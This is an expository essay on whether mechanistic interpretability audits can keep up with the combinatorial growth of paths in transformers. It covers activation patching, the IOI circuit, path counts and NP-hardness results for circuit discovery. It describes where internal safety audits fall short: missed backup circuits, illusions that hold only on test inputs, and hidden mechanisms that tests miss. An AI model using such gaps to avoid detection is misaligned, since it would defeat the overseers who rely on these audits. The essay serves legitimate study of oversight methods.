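# Can Exhaustive Mechanistic Audits Keep Pace with the Growth of Internal Pathways in AI Models?

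## What an exhaustive audit would have to cover

A mechanistic audit examines the inside of a neural network to find out which parts produce which behaviour. In ordinary testing, an evaluator instead sends prompts to a model and judges the replies. The audit methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Audits are attractive for safety because a model that passes every test may still contain mechanisms that would make it behave differently on a prompt nobody tried. They are difficult because large models have many interacting parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put incompleteness first among the field's limitations, since an analyst can find one real causal route to a behaviour and miss the others.

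### Transformers as graphs

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one position gives every earlier position a weight (it "attends" to some more than others) and adds a weighted mix of their information to its own position. The MLP block transforms the information already at each position, handling each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

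The way the layers connect makes this architecture convenient to take apart. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described each position as carrying a running sum, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP block reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test animal, the final state at a position is

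h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ is the combined output of the first layer's attention heads, and m₁ is the output of its MLP block. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, most of which analysts can fold into the neighbouring parts.) Newer models alter the insides of the heads and blocks but keep the sum.

The usual unit of inspection is the component, meaning one attention head or one MLP block. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Each component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, where it stays unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Such a direct connection is an edge. A chain of edges from the model's input to its output is a path, and paths far outnumber edges in all but the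 smallest models. A circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers can read a component's activations, the numbers it outputs on a given prompt, to see what information is there. To learn whether the model uses that information, they have to alter the computation and see whether the model's output changes.

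Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. This is imprecise because a model's activations can hold several facts at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations hold the facts that the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence is about a location. Ablating an activation removes whichever of these facts it carried, so a damaged answer does not show which one mattered.

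Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method to lay readers with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and token position with the saved Eiffel Tower value. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to decide the city. If the answer stays at "Rome", the information was somewhere else, and the researcher tries the next layer or position. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so the comparison holds language and topic constant.

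Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching sends the new value to only one chosen target, so it tests a single connection. Path patching was the main method in the best-known circuit study of a language model.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple procedure solves it by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Researchers still use IOI as a test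 case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and the sentence templates vary in controlled ways.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the attention heads that wrote directly to the final scores, then the heads that fed those, and so on back towards the input. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
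|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that word, and so locate the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the news of the repetition to the end of the sentence |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
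| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push the score of the copied name down |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are out of action |

The signal starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads there get the same position indirectly, by attending to the word "went", which Previous Token heads have already marked as following "John". At the last word of the prompt, the S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information into the residual stream. This changes the Name Mover heads' queries, so they attend to "Mary" instead of either "John" and copy her name to the output.

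This route mostly carries information about the unwanted name's position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the part of the S-Inhibition signal that identifies the name with a random name, the average lead of "Mary" fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they reversed the part that gives the position, the lead fell to −0.99, meaning the model preferred "John". The Negative Name Movers are harder to explain, but Wang and colleagues guess that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

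### Judging a circuit

A circuit diagram can look convincing and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria for judging one. All three use a score F, the average lead of the correct name. M is the whole model, and C is the circuit running alone, with every head outside it ablated.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit alone reproduces the model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit's 26 heads recovered 87% of the model's performance.

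A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which would do the job. An analyst who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but only half the explanation. To detect such omissions, the analyst can knock out the same heads in both the circuit and the model. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that built subsets one head at a time to widen the gap found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire original lead.

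A circuit is minimal if no part of it is superfluous. Removing each head should change the result in at least one situation, perhaps only after certain other heads are removed. All 26 heads passed this test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original lead.

Faithfulness is the easiest of the three to measure, but also the most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, yet random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete. An analyst can't simply look up the correct circuit either. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain a provably correct one for a real-world transformer.

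### Features and superposition

Heads and MLP blocks may not be the natural units to inspect. Many researchers think the meaningful unit is the feature, a direction in a model's activations that stands for one recognisable property, such as a gender or a famous person. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could store far more features than that if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because when one feature is active, several others appear slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, including one that had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important; when they were rarely active, it stored more. Superposition would explain why single neurons, the individual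 units inside an MLP block, often respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that attention heads do the same. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons too. But if it is correct, an auditor who has labelled every head and neuron has labelled mixtures of features, and needs another tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

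### Every part, every interaction, every input

"Exhaustive" can mean three different things, and an audit can achieve one of them while getting nowhere on the others.

Coverage of parts means that the auditor has examined every component, neuron or feature. A proposal to check every feature of a model for signs of danger would require this. It is the least demanding of the three kinds of coverage because the work grows in proportion to the number of parts, but that number depends heavily on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models of two to four billion parameters, which had between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Components proved too coarse a unit. With one of the two search methods, ablating the circuit for a different task hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits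 did distinguish between tasks, but they changed from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Even the IOI study did not cover every part. It left the MLP blocks unexplained, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task with all the MLP blocks after the first removed.

Covering interactions means also knowing how the parts act together. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, ablating just one of them changes nothing, so a part-by-part audit would clear both. Connections have the same problem. Tan and colleagues calculated that when small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ arrive together along two edges into the same component, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by roughly Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q is a matrix describing how the output curves as that component's input varies.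 Unless this term is zero, an auditor cannot score the edges one at a time and add up the results. GPT-2 small's 156 components form 12,090 pairs, 620,620 triples, and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ combinations of all sizes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, make the same point about neurons: searching them singly is straightforward, but enumerating all 2ⁿ combinations is possible only in theory.

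Coverage of inputs means that the account holds for whatever anyone may type. Patching alone cannot establish this, because its results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. The IOI sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, which produce millions of sentences of nearly the same shape. Wang and colleagues then repeated the other name as well, by adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model now preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences, and the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" too, which the circuit analysis had not covered. Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report "behavioural coverage", the share of prompts on which the identified parts have a noticeable effect. That would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to choose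 the prompts. Long answers are also harder to cover, because most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token and a harmful plan may take thousands.

The best-known circuit in the field covers one behaviour of a small model, on sentences of one pattern, and leaves out the MLP blocks. Commercial models are far larger, and each added layer gives information new routes from input to output. As models grow, can auditors still check enough of the parts, their interactions and the possible inputs to know what a model will do?

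## How the number of paths grows with depth and width

Anyone can count the paths in a standard transformer from two published numbers, the number of layers (L) and the number of attention heads per layer (H), after deciding how finely to divide each head. A head reads the residual stream to form a query at its own position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and a key determines how much attention that key's position gets, and the values hold the information that the head copies. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the query, key and value as separate inputs, as is common in circuit research. This distinguishes a signal that changes where the head attends, through the query, from one that changes what it copies, through the value.

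### Paths, edges and subgraphs

Consider a single path on its way up through one layer. At the attention heads, it either stays in the residual stream or enters one of the H heads through one of three inputs, which makes 1 + 3H options. It can't visit two heads in the same layer, because they work in parallel. At the MLP block it has two options, to stay in the stream or to enter the block. The choice made in one layer doesn't restrict the choice in the next, so the options multiply:

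paths = (2(1 + 3H))ᴸ

With 12 heads, each layer of GPT-2 small has 2 × 37 = 74 options, so its 12 layers give 74¹² paths, or about 2.7 × 10²². An auditor who checked a billion paths every second would need about 850,000 years to check them all.

There are far fewer edges than paths. Each input can receive an edge from the token's starting vector and from every component before it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in total, with 31,320 into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. A computer can test that many one by one. But a circuit is a selection of edges, and each edge can be in or out, so there are 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. Many of these subgraphs are useless because they don't connect the input to the output, but ruling those out still leaves far too many to try.

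The same rules give 3,877,661 edges for CodeLlama-13B, a larger code-writing model from Meta with 40 layers of 40 heads each. This agrees with the 3.88 million that Bhaskar and colleagues report. The table also includes Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and two hypothetical versions of GPT-2 small.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 2.7 × 10²² |
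| GPT-2 small, twice the heads | 12 | 24 | 121,915 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-2 small, twice the layers | 24 | 12 | 134,245 | 7.3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 | 1.6 × 10⁷³ |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 | 40 | 3,877,661 | 2.3 × 10⁹⁵ |

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Each additional layer multiplies it by 74 in GPT-2 small and by 194 in Llama-3.1-8B, and doubling the number of layers squares it. At a fixed depth of L layers, the number of paths is a polynomial of degree L in the number of heads per layer, H. Doubling H therefore multiplies the paths by almost 2ᴸ, which is about 3,500 in GPT-2 small. The number of edges grows roughly as 1.5 × H²L², so doubling either H or L roughly quadruples it. Making the vectors longer without adding heads changes none of these counts.

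Newer models can be deeper still. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) lists 64 layers for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Even if an analyst treats all the attention in a layer as one unit with one input, each layer offers four options, so the model has 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, paths. The same coarse count gives only about 17 million for GPT-2 small. A model with 64 layers and Llama's 32 ordinary heads in each would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁴⁶ paths by the finer count.

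### Token positions, features and experts

These figures are low because they don't distinguish between the token positions at which a component acts. A head can read from any earlier token through its keys or values, so paths through the same head can come from different tokens. For the 14-token IOI prompt about Mary and John, counting every way of moving between tokens raises GPT-2 small's total, for paths that end at the last token, from 2.7 × 10²² to about 1.1 × 10²⁸.

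The number of edges also grows, though less dramatically. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. An analyst could ignore positions to keep the graph small, but an edge may have a positive effect on the answer at one position and a negative effect at another, and the two scores cancel when added. In GPT-2 small, allowing this cancellation replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to a different sample of prompts replaced 3.9%.

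Dividing the model into smaller units increases the number of paths much more. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) works with individual neurons, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in each MLP block. If a path can pass through any one of them, each MLP block offers 14,337 options instead of two, and the model's total rises from 10⁷³ to about 10¹⁹⁶. Using features as the units would raise the total again wherever a layer stores more features than it has neurons. But only a small share of features are active on any one prompt, so the graph for a single prompt can be much smaller than the whole model's.

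Mixture-of-experts models also have many paths that are inactive for any given token. Each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and the router picks eight. Counting the option to bypass the experts, a path has 129 options at that layer across all prompts, but only nine for any particular token. The router can pick its eight experts in about 1.4 × 10¹² ways, and a new selection is made in every layer. An auditor who has mapped the active paths on one prompt may find different ones active on the next.

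### Path expansion

Counting paths matters because, in some simple transformers, each path makes a separate contribution to the output. Elhage and colleagues showed this for models with attention heads but no MLP blocks, using a technique they call path expansion.

Take a model with two layers and one head in each, h₁ and h₂. Write 1 for staying in the residual stream. The model applies (1 + h₁) and then (1 + h₂), and multiplying out gives

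(1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁

Each term is a path. The first goes straight from the token to the output, so it can only reflect which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The next two pass through one head each. The last passes through both, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head because it behaves like a separate head, with an attention pattern that is the product of the two heads' patterns. If each head attends to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

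Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of virtual heads built from two heads grows with its square and the number built from three grows with its cube. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gives the exact number of paths through k heads in a model with L layers of H heads each, which is Hᵏ times the number of ways to choose k layers out of L. An attention-only model the size of GPT-2 small would have 144 heads, 9,504 virtual heads made of two and 380,160 made of three. With the direct path and all the longer combinations, the expansion has 13¹² terms, or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

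That is a billion times fewer than the 2.7 × 10²² paths counted earlier. Part of the difference comes from the missing MLP blocks, and the rest from the queries and keys, which the expansion doesn't follow. A head multiplies its queries by its keys and passes the results through softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. Neither step is linear, so the heads' outputs don't simply add up. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with those patterns held fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The sum is exact, but it explains only what the heads moved. Explaining why they attended where they did takes a separate expansion for each head, with one set of paths feeding its queries and another feeding its keys.

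Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, avoid the problem by using a simplified network in which every head computes its attention pattern directly from the original input, so no head can alter where a later one attends. The output is then a sum over Hᴸ paths, one for each choice of a head per layer. In real language models, heads can alter where later ones attend, and there are also MLP blocks.

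### Why MLP blocks break the sum

An MLP block adds up everything it receives before applying a nonlinear function. One such function, f(x) = max(0, x), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If one path delivers 3 and another delivers −2, the block outputs f(1) = 1. Applying f to each path separately and adding the results would give f(3) + f(−2) = 3. Multiplying out (1 + MLP)(1 + attention) as if both were ordinary numbers therefore doesn't give what the model computes.

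The correct way to unroll the model is to nest the functions. For two blocks f₁ and f₂ and a starting vector h₀, the output is

h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

Four paths lead from input to output here, but the formula has only three terms because the last one mixes two paths inside f₂. Dividing that term between the two paths requires a further rule.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish two views of a model that remain valid when it includes MLP blocks. Both compute exactly what the model computes. In the edge view, each component appears once and has an edge from every earlier component. In the tree view, the analyst copies a component for every route from it to the output, so that each path has its own branch. A researcher can then change the input to one branch and leave the others unchanged, which is the most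 precise way to test a path. But the tree has as many branches as the model has paths, and Miller and colleagues note that such tests are often intractable. They left them out of their experiments.

A nonlinear model can be written as a sum of path terms plus a remainder. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this by approximating each block with a polynomial, much like a Taylor series, which gives one term for each of the 2ᴸ paths through L blocks. The remainder belongs to no path. It is zero in a linear network, but in general it doesn't vanish even as the polynomials become more detailed. In the paper's experiments, the path terms often came close to the original model's logits, so the approximation can be informative, but an auditor who relied on it would still have to work out what the remainder contained.

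### Adding up paths without listing them

The huge counts are less alarming than they look, because a computer can often add up a quantity over every path without visiting the paths one at a time. Suppose two edges of strength a and b lead into a component, and two edges of strength c and d lead out of it. If the strength of a path is the product of its edges, the four paths have a total strength of

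ac + ad + bc + bd = (a + b)(c + d)

The right-hand side needs one multiplication instead of four. A chain of 50 such stages has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, paths, and computing their total takes 49 multiplications.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, relies on this trick. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an earlier value changed very slightly. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the gradient is exactly a sum over all the paths from that value to the output, where each path contributes the product of the gradients along its edges. This holds for MLP blocks too, because any smooth function behaves like a straight line over a tiny enough change. Backpropagation's running time is proportional to the number of edges.

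The same procedure can compute more than sums. When Du and colleagues replaced addition with taking the maximum, it found the single path with the largest gradient. Another substitution measured whether the gradient was concentrated in a few paths or spread over many. *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition* (2023) states the general theorem that if the two operations obey the same distributive law as addition and multiplication, the time needed grows only linearly with the number of components and edges. The saving is large in practice. An earlier method, which listed every path, handled 40,000 of them in a two-layer recurrent network, but its developers had to use an approximation for BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Du and colleagues applied their method to BERT directly. When they studied how BERT matches verbs to their subjects, they found that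 most of the gradient through the last attention layer ran through the keys of the subject tokens.

Using gradients to total the effects of paths has two limits for an audit. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes around one prompt, but removing a component is a large change, and the effects of large changes don't multiply neatly along a path. Opposite effects can also cancel in the total. If one path raises the score of a dangerous answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is zero. An analyst can add up absolute values instead with the same amount of computation, which would reveal that the paths had effects but not what the paths were for.

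### Measuring all paths of one length

Elhage and colleagues worked out a way to use actual ablations rather than gradients. It measures the importance of all the paths through a given number of heads at once, in attention-only models, by running the model repeatedly on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save what each head outputs, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the output, so the error in the predictions shows how well the model does with that path alone.
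3. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Each head computed these from the bare tokens, so the output now includes paths through one head but nothing longer. Save the heads' new outputs.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Every repetition admits paths that are one head longer.

The drop in error from one run to the next is the contribution of the paths added in the later run. A 12-layer model would need 14 runs, although its expansion has 2.3 × 10¹³ terms.

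In a two-layer model, the paths through two heads, called virtual heads, made only a small difference. Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone trying to understand the model should focus on the direct path and individual heads, especially those in the second layer. They warned that virtual heads could matter more in larger models.

The result is limited because fixing the attention patterns hides every case in which one head changes where another attends, and the model's most interesting behavior depended on such cases. Its induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, depend on a first-layer head that feeds their keys, much as in the IOI circuit. The test counts this two-head route as part of a fixed pattern. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a bug in the code behind their diagram of the connections between heads, and the corrected diagram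 showed more interaction than they had first reported.

### Do long paths matter?

If models relied only on short paths, auditors could ignore most paths. A computer could list every path that visits three components or fewer, of which there are about 11 million in GPT-2 small and about 4.5 billion in Llama-3.1-8B.

The idea that short paths matter most comes from research on image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied an image classifier with 54 blocks. A path can enter or skip each block, so there are 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, paths, and over 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Deleting one block destroys half of all paths, yet for most blocks this had no noticeable effect on accuracy. In an older kind of network without skip connections, which has only one path, deleting any layer reduced accuracy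 to chance.

Veit and colleagues then sampled paths of each length and found that the gradient travelling along them shrank roughly exponentially with length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which made up 0.45% of all paths. To test whether the longer paths were needed, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that training mostly used short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

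This is good evidence that very long paths contributed little to that classifier's training. It is less helpful to an auditor, since 0.45% of 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths is still about 80 trillion. The gradient measurements also describe how the network learned, which may differ from how it computes answers after training.

Dong and colleagues ran a more direct test on small transformers with six layers and two or three heads per layer. They trained the models to memorise random labels, sort letters, or find the outermost points in a set. Then they picked random paths of a given length and tried to solve the task using only the sum of those paths. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They explain this with a proof that stacking attention layers without skip connections or MLP blocks makes all the tokens'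 vectors converge extremely quickly to the same vector. The outputs of a long path through many heads converge in the same way.

But their paths, like those in the expansion of Elhage and colleagues, follow only what the heads copy. Each path's formula contains the attention patterns of the heads along it, and earlier layers may have strongly shaped those patterns. In the IOI circuit, for example, the route from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers passes through four heads, and two of the links work by changing where the next head attends. An audit that stopped at three components would miss this route, and so might one that held the attention patterns fixed.

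Studies of larger language models have looked at layers rather than paths, and their results are mixed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Layers in the second half generally added much less than those in the first, although the decline was gentler in Qwen 3, and one model seemed to use all its layers. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), by contrast, argues that information also reaches a token indirectly, through the tokens in between, and that the influence of these indirect paths compounds. Adjusting the attention mechanism to account for them made the models better at predicting text.

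Gahtan and colleagues give a reason to be careful with claims that a model wastes its depth. They calculated an "effective depth" for 16 language models from the similarity of the residual stream between layers. Models with at least seven billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. These low scores don't justify skipping layers in an audit, because the residual stream is a running sum, which can change slowly even when every layer contributes. Gahtan and colleagues proved that if each of a model's L layers added something equally large and entirely unrelated to the other layers' additions, the score would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

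Larger graphs may not have larger circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a form of extra training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer edges. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many candidate edges as GPT-2 small, yet its condensed circuits were of similar size. They used a median of 0.37% of its edges, compared with 7.5% in GPT-2 small, although the trend across all 32 combinations of task and model wasn't statistically significant. The extra training alters the model, so its original circuits may have been larger. If circuits in unaltered models stay small too, an auditor could read one fairly easily after finding it. The hard part would be the search, which already has 2³²⁴⁹¹ candidates in GPT-2 small.

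## What complexity theory says about finding circuits

A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. The number of routes between two cities can grow exponentially with the number of junctions, but a navigation app still finds the shortest one quickly. It only needs to store the best route to each junction, because a longer way of reaching a junction can't be part of the shortest route overall. Finding the path with the largest gradient in BERT was fast for a similar reason. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, warn against concluding that circuit search is intractable just because there are exponentially many circuits. They proved which searches are hard and which are easy for one kind of network.

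### Three kinds of hardness

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n². The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. In the clique problem, for example, the input is a list of people and who knows whom, and the task is to find k people who all know one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up each pair, but no known algorithm finds such groups quickly in every case.

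A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as the clique problem, is NP-complete. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

An NP-hard problem can still be practical to solve if the running time grows exponentially only with a quantity that stays small. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps is practical for k = 10 even if n is in the billions. A problem with such an algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k. The clique problem is fixed-parameter intractable, assuming another standard conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Trying every group of ten among a million people would mean checking about 3 × 10⁵³ groups, and theorists don't expect any method to avoid this kind of growth.

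A problem is inapproximable if no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution close to the best one. How close depends on the theorem.

### Finding a small sufficient circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of layers of neurons, and treated each neuron as a unit. They call a circuit in a network M sufficient for an input x if it gives the same output as M on x after all the other neurons are deleted. In their basic problem, the auditor is given M, x and a budget of u neurons, and must find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons or report that none exists. Without the budget, the auditor could always return the whole network.

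The proof that the problem is NP-hard turns the clique problem into a neural network. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of people who know each other, and one output neuron. The input neuron switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both people are on, and the output neuron switches on only if enough pair neurons are on.

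Suppose the task is to find a clique of four, meaning four people who all know one another. A clique of four contains six pairs of people who know each other, so the output neuron requires six such pairs. The auditor gets a budget of 12 neurons: four people, six pairs, the input and the output. The auditor can keep the output on within this budget only by choosing a clique, since no other group of four contains six such pairs. An algorithm that quickly found small circuits would therefore quickly find cliques. Finding small circuits is also in NP, because running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, so the problem is NP-complete.

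This network has only four layers, so keeping models shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. The problem remains fixed-parameter intractable with respect to depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit. The search may therefore be hard even if circuits stay small as models grow. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the total number of neurons, but that only means an auditor can try every subset of neurons in a tiny network.

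Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help much either. Under the same kind of conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within every percentage the auditor might choose, however small. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally, either by giving a wrong answer or by running slowly. Their theorem on percentages doesn't exclude a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times larger than necessary. For the related problem of finding a small set of neurons to patch, they rule out such a guarantee for any constant factor.

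### One input or every input

Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it matches the model on a given finite set of inputs, and global if it matches on every possible input. Running a local circuit on the given inputs is enough to check it. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a disagreement on any of them means the circuit is not global. Finding a small global circuit is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is harder than NP.

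An auditor can efficiently translate the local problem into SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. SAT is also NP-complete, but solvers developed over decades work well on many large formulas. The global problem has no efficient translation into SAT unless the two classes are equal. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in complexity between the local and global problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but not elsewhere.

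In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) measured a similar gap for inputs instead of circuits. He divided each image of a handwritten digit into 16 blocks with four possible values each, and asked how many blocks a user must keep to recover every prediction of an image classifier. Eleven were enough for the 510 distinct test images, but 15 were necessary for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. An auditor who relied on the test images would have wrongly dismissed four blocks.

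Explanations can change even when an input barely does. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In GPT-2's worst layer, the two lists had 27% of their features in common with one feature-extraction tool and 70% with another. The tools don't explain all of the change, since the model's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of these small edits.

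Global questions aren't always harder than local ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that identify the input features behind a prediction. Global explanations of this kind, with guarantees, can be computed in polynomial time even for neural networks, while computing local ones remains NP-hard. So the gap that Adolfi and colleagues found for circuits doesn't apply to every kind of explanation.

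### Other questions an auditor might ask

Adolfi and colleagues went through a range of questions about MLPs in the same way.

| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
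| Can patching at most u neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most u neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a suspect set? | coNP-complete, but feasible for a small set | coNP-hard, but feasible for a small set and few input neurons |
| Which circuit has at least one known breaking point? | Polynomial time | Open |
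| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not another? | Polynomial time | Open |

The class #P contains counting problems. Counting the sufficient circuits would help an auditor judge whether a rough search is likely to find one, but it is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit a necessary circuit. Ablating it disables every sufficient circuit at once, which would be especially valuable for safety because backup circuits may take over if an auditor deletes just one. But finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard, and the standard approximation schemes also fail for this problem.

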